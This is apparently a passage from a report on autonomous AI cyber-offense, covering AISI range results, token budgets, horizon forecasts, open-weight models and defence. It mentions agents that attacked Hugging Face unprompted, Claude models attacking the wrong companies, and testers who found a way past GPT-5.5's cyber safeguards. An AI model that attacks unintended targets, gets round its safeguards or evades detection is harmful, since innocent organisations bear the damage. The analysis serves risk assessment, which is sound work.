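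These cases do not show that criminals or states can now give an agent a target and have it carry out the intrusion without further direction. In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems of this kind. The attack on Hugging Face does not contradict that, because no attacker was behind it. Sysdig's ransomware case is the closest known candidate. To determine whether it qualifies, investigators would need to know what instructions the agent received, who chose the victim, and whether anyone intervened before the ransom demand.

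## What capability trends relieve and what they leave

The February assessment quickly went out of date because models kept improving. They have improved much faster at some parts of an intrusion than at others, so the four bottlenecks are not easing at the same rate.

### AISI's ranges from April to December 2026

AISI's cyber ranges are a good record of progress on whole intrusions, because several generations of models have attempted the same networks. "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in April, takes place in a simulated company with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The agent starts on the network without credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

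A second range, "Cooling Tower", has only seven steps and ends in an attack on industrial control equipment. The table gives results from spring 2026 for attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 16 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
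| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | About 22 | Never |
| GPT-5.5, May update | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Chance could explain the rise from three completions to six, because there were so few attempts. The completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before. "Cooling Tower" also shows that step count is a poor measure of difficulty. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment.

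AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish; an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

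GPT-5.6 Sol had looked almost as good as GPT-6 Astra on single tasks. Irregular found that Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while Astra averaged 100% in both. Small differences in single skills can grow large over a long chain, but a model can also fail every time because it lacks one essential skill. Zero Energy seems to have required original research. According to Help Net Security, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

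AISI's staff spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that they expected it to remain a challenge for much longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable view of the models' abilities, since they might do better with a better scaffold or a larger budget. But the results don't show that the models would do at least as well against a real company, because the range had no defenders and was set up incorrectly.

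### Larger budgets and cheaper attempts

An attacker can get better results from the same model by paying for more tokens. AISI ran models on "The Last Ones" with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the models kept making more progress as the budget grew. The extra tokens let an agent examine more machines, follow more leads and recover from more dead ends.

Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, probably because an agent needs to notice its mistakes before it can use the extra time to correct them. The agents in the Canadian study that kept repeating a failed log-in would have spent much of a larger budget doing the same thing.

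The token budget can determine whether a model appears capable in a test at all. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on the Zero Energy range. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would probably have recorded mostly failures and might have concluded that the range was still too hard.

Attempts are also getting cheaper. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the $168 median, a criminal group could make 60 attempts for about $10,000, not counting expenses such as machines to work from or people to find targets.

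Criminals seem to be using AI more because it makes attempts cheaper than because it gives them new skills. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that the tools behind the attacks since September 2026 made attackers faster and more persistent at a lower cost, but gave them no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

A larger token budget is less useful on a monitored network, because using more tokens usually means taking more actions that someone could notice. Suppose that for every 10 million tokens an agent uses at Tarn Valves, there is a 5% chance that the contractor detects the group and shuts it out. An agent that needs 100 million tokens then has a 40% chance of being shut out before it finishes.

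### How AISI measures the length of cyber tasks

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon for cyber tasks, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Each task isolates a skill, such as working out how a program functions or exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was 16 minutes of expert work.

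The pace has quickened with each estimate:

- In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means it grew almost threefold in a year.
- In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year.
- By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

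If Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon had grown at the February rate, it would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend for the best models, though that would explain little of such a wide gap.

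These results also mean that AISI's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and the tasks can't measure the limit of a model that completes them all. To keep the tasks useful for measurement, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks on every attempt under that limit, and completed the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

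The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Its implications for whole intrusions are less clear. The first version of Mythos Preview failed seven of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", although AISI estimates that a human could complete that attack in less than twice the time of its longest single task. Combining many kinds of work was evidently harder than doing one kind for a long time.

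### From sixteen hours to a working month

METR's horizon for software work offers another way to estimate when longer operations might become possible. In March 2026 METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success at no less than 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the recent rate, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven, METR's older rate. The table adds two harder targets. For the higher success rate, it assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, a ratio within the range METR found in 2025.

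| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.7 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| Six working months, 50% success | 6.0 | March 2028 | September 2029 |

The same method, applied to figures available in early 2026, suggested that AI systems might run long campaigns alone between 2028 and 2030. GPT-5.2's software horizon was about six and a half hours in December 2025. If software horizons doubled every seven months from there, they would reach a working month in the second half of 2028. AISI's figure for the cyber horizon at 50% success was 80 minutes in mid-2025, which would reach a working month in early 2030 if it doubled every eight months.

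Most of the difference between those dates and May 2027 comes from the doubling time. Starting from METR's newer figure brings the date forward from late summer 2028 to March 2028. Using four months per doubling instead of seven brings it forward another ten months. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether a growth rate observed for about two years continues.

Even if it does, software tasks are a weak guide to intrusions. A programmer's task usually has a clear goal and tests that show whether the code works, and nobody is trying to stop the programmer. An intruder might have to guess what a successful result looks like while the contractor changes passwords. An agent that fails half its programming tasks can retry them, but one that sets off the alarm at Tarn may lose its only account.

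Progress also differs between kinds of work. METR found in 2025 that time horizons for using a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, though they seemed to be growing at a similar rate. ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw partly because it could not use graphical interfaces. If an operation needs several abilities, the slowest to improve may determine when an agent can complete it.

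A working month also measures labour rather than elapsed time, so a longer horizon is weak evidence of whether an agent could last through the five-week wait at Tarn.

The method can also give dates that are too late. METR's 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and if the true figure was 32 hours, every date in the table should be one doubling time earlier. Attackers also may not need a single model that can work reliably for a month, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did together what one agent might not have managed alone.

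### When attackers can run the models themselves

Companies delay criminals' use of the strongest models by restricting access and filtering requests. Developers of open-weight models can't do this, because they publish the trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can run it and remove its safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

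If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model four to seven months behind the best model can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, that lag would put an equally capable open-weight model between January and April 2027. AISI is more cautious and, according to Fakti.bg, says only that comparable cyber capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027.

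Open-weight models might lag closed models by longer on whole intrusions than on single tasks. Recent closed models gain more from large token budgets than their predecessors did, and an open-weight model could match their results on short tasks without gaining as much from a larger budget. Running a very large model for 70 million tokens also requires expensive hardware, though an attacker could rent it or use stolen accounts.

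Until then, much depends on how well the closed models refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, but an attacker who finds one method that works can often use it repeatedly. AISI's testers took six hours to find a method that worked on every harmful cyber request they tried with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

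### OpenAI's Critical level

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. As *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) paraphrases the definition, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems without a person guiding each step.
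- It can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when it is given nothing more than a goal.

A model can be labelled Critical either for discovering flaws or for carrying out attacks when given only a goal, so the label does not by itself mean that a model can carry out an intrusion from end to end. A model could qualify by discovering flaws while people still chose the victims, decided which flaws to use and directed everything after the break-in. Only the second ability comes close to end-to-end autonomy, and even then the definition does not cover whether the model can keep its access for weeks or avoid attacking the wrong company.

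When OpenAI applied the label, the public evidence was stronger for finding flaws. Irregular had seen GPT-6 Astra consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities in a range of targets. But it also reported that these abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

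Zero Energy later provided evidence that the model could attack when given only a goal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the simulated network's security design had been reviewed. The models received only an objective, and AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards for the test.

### How far each bottleneck has eased

Better self-checking has partly relieved the bottleneck in target validation. The Astra models repeatedly designed experiments to test their own guesses, which makes a model less likely to report a flaw that does not exist. The false reports that troubled GTG-1002's operators should become less of a problem where a finding can be clearly tested.

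It is much less certain whether the models are better at recognising the intended victim. AISI ran the Zero Energy range with the internet off, so the models could not attack an outside company by mistake. The range therefore provides no evidence about the error that led Claude models to attack real companies. A more capable model has more ways to investigate who owns a server, but it can also do more damage before it finds out.

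Cheaper attempts help an attacker that will accept any company as a target. If the first ten targets have no usable flaw, the agent can try another ten. Cheaper attempts do little for the group at Tarn, which needs one particular set of drawings. An agent that attacked all 60 machines in the group's first survey would spend part of its budget on the 11 that belong to another company, and each of those attacks could bring in another set of investigators.

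Privilege escalation is the bottleneck that has eased the most. Specialised training has made it cheap on single machines, where a small model learned to exploit familiar weaknesses for about $121. Across networks, models' ability to work through longer tasks has helped. Zero Energy required models to work towards control of a separate research domain, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for less than a day's work by many penetration testers costs.

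A model that can discover new flaws may also succeed where no known path exists. If the small model has a usable path on 30% of machines, and this model finds one on half of the rest, the share rises to 65%. These percentages are invented, and the real gain could be much smaller. Zero Energy's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models may have used flaws that an up-to-date company would already have fixed.

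The evidence that models are getting better at maintaining access is weak. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. This single comparison of two models from the same company does not prove that evasion has stopped improving, but it suggests that training a model to attack better does not necessarily make it harder to detect.

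Faster models reduce the risk of detection while there is work to do. At the 4.8% daily chance of detection implied by Mandiant's median dwell time, the risk would be 8% for GPT-6 Astra's median run and 3% for GPT-6.2 Astra's, though neither model can shorten the wait at Tarn.

Open-weight models will remove the threat of a provider ban, and cheap tokens will let agents check their records more often. Neither will stop the contractor from noticing a strange login.

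The human supervision bottleneck is easing faster for criminals than for spies. As models get cheaper, human review makes up a larger share of a run's cost. If a run needs three ten-minute reviews by someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, the reviews add $30. This raises the price of GPT-6 Astra's median run by 7%, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 18% and that of a $50 run by 60%. Criminals with little to lose from a mistake therefore have a growing reason to skip the reviews.

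Even if models get cheaper, a state that fears exposure or retaliation, or needs legal authority, still has reason to keep a person involved. AISI says that a person steering the agent could also improve the results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. A test of autonomy could therefore understate the danger from a skilled person working with the same model.

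### Defenders with the same models

Companies can use these models to find weaknesses before an intruder does. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it claimed the model had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

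AISI describes a similar test of its own research platform, in which attacking agents tried to get past permission boundaries, read other researchers' data or steal credentials. It used three methods, each needing more human time to start than the one before. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent used an ordinary researcher's access to probe a test version, and a human security researcher worked alongside a model.

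A defender has advantages in such a search. Tarn could give an agent a map of its network, let it work openly without worrying about alarms, and repeat the test every month. Because Tarn knows which machines it owns, it would not have to worry about testing someone else's by mistake.

But finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it in time, and an intruder needs only one unfixed flaw. Suppose Tarn has five separate paths to its file server and an 80% chance of closing each one before the group arrives. The chance that at least one stays open is still 67%. Raising the chance of closing each path to 95% lowers that figure to 23%.

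The speed of the new models makes delays in fixing vulnerabilities more harmful. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot update or monitor them. This advice is impractical for some organisations. ITPro notes that energy companies still depend on old systems never designed to connect to the internet.

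Models can also help defenders sort and respond to alerts, which would make it harder for intruders to maintain access. If better monitoring doubled the daily chance of detection from 4.8% to 9.6%, an intruder's chance of lasting five weeks at Tarn would fall from 18% to 3%. For an intruder who needs only one day, the chance of escaping detection would fall from 95% to 90%.
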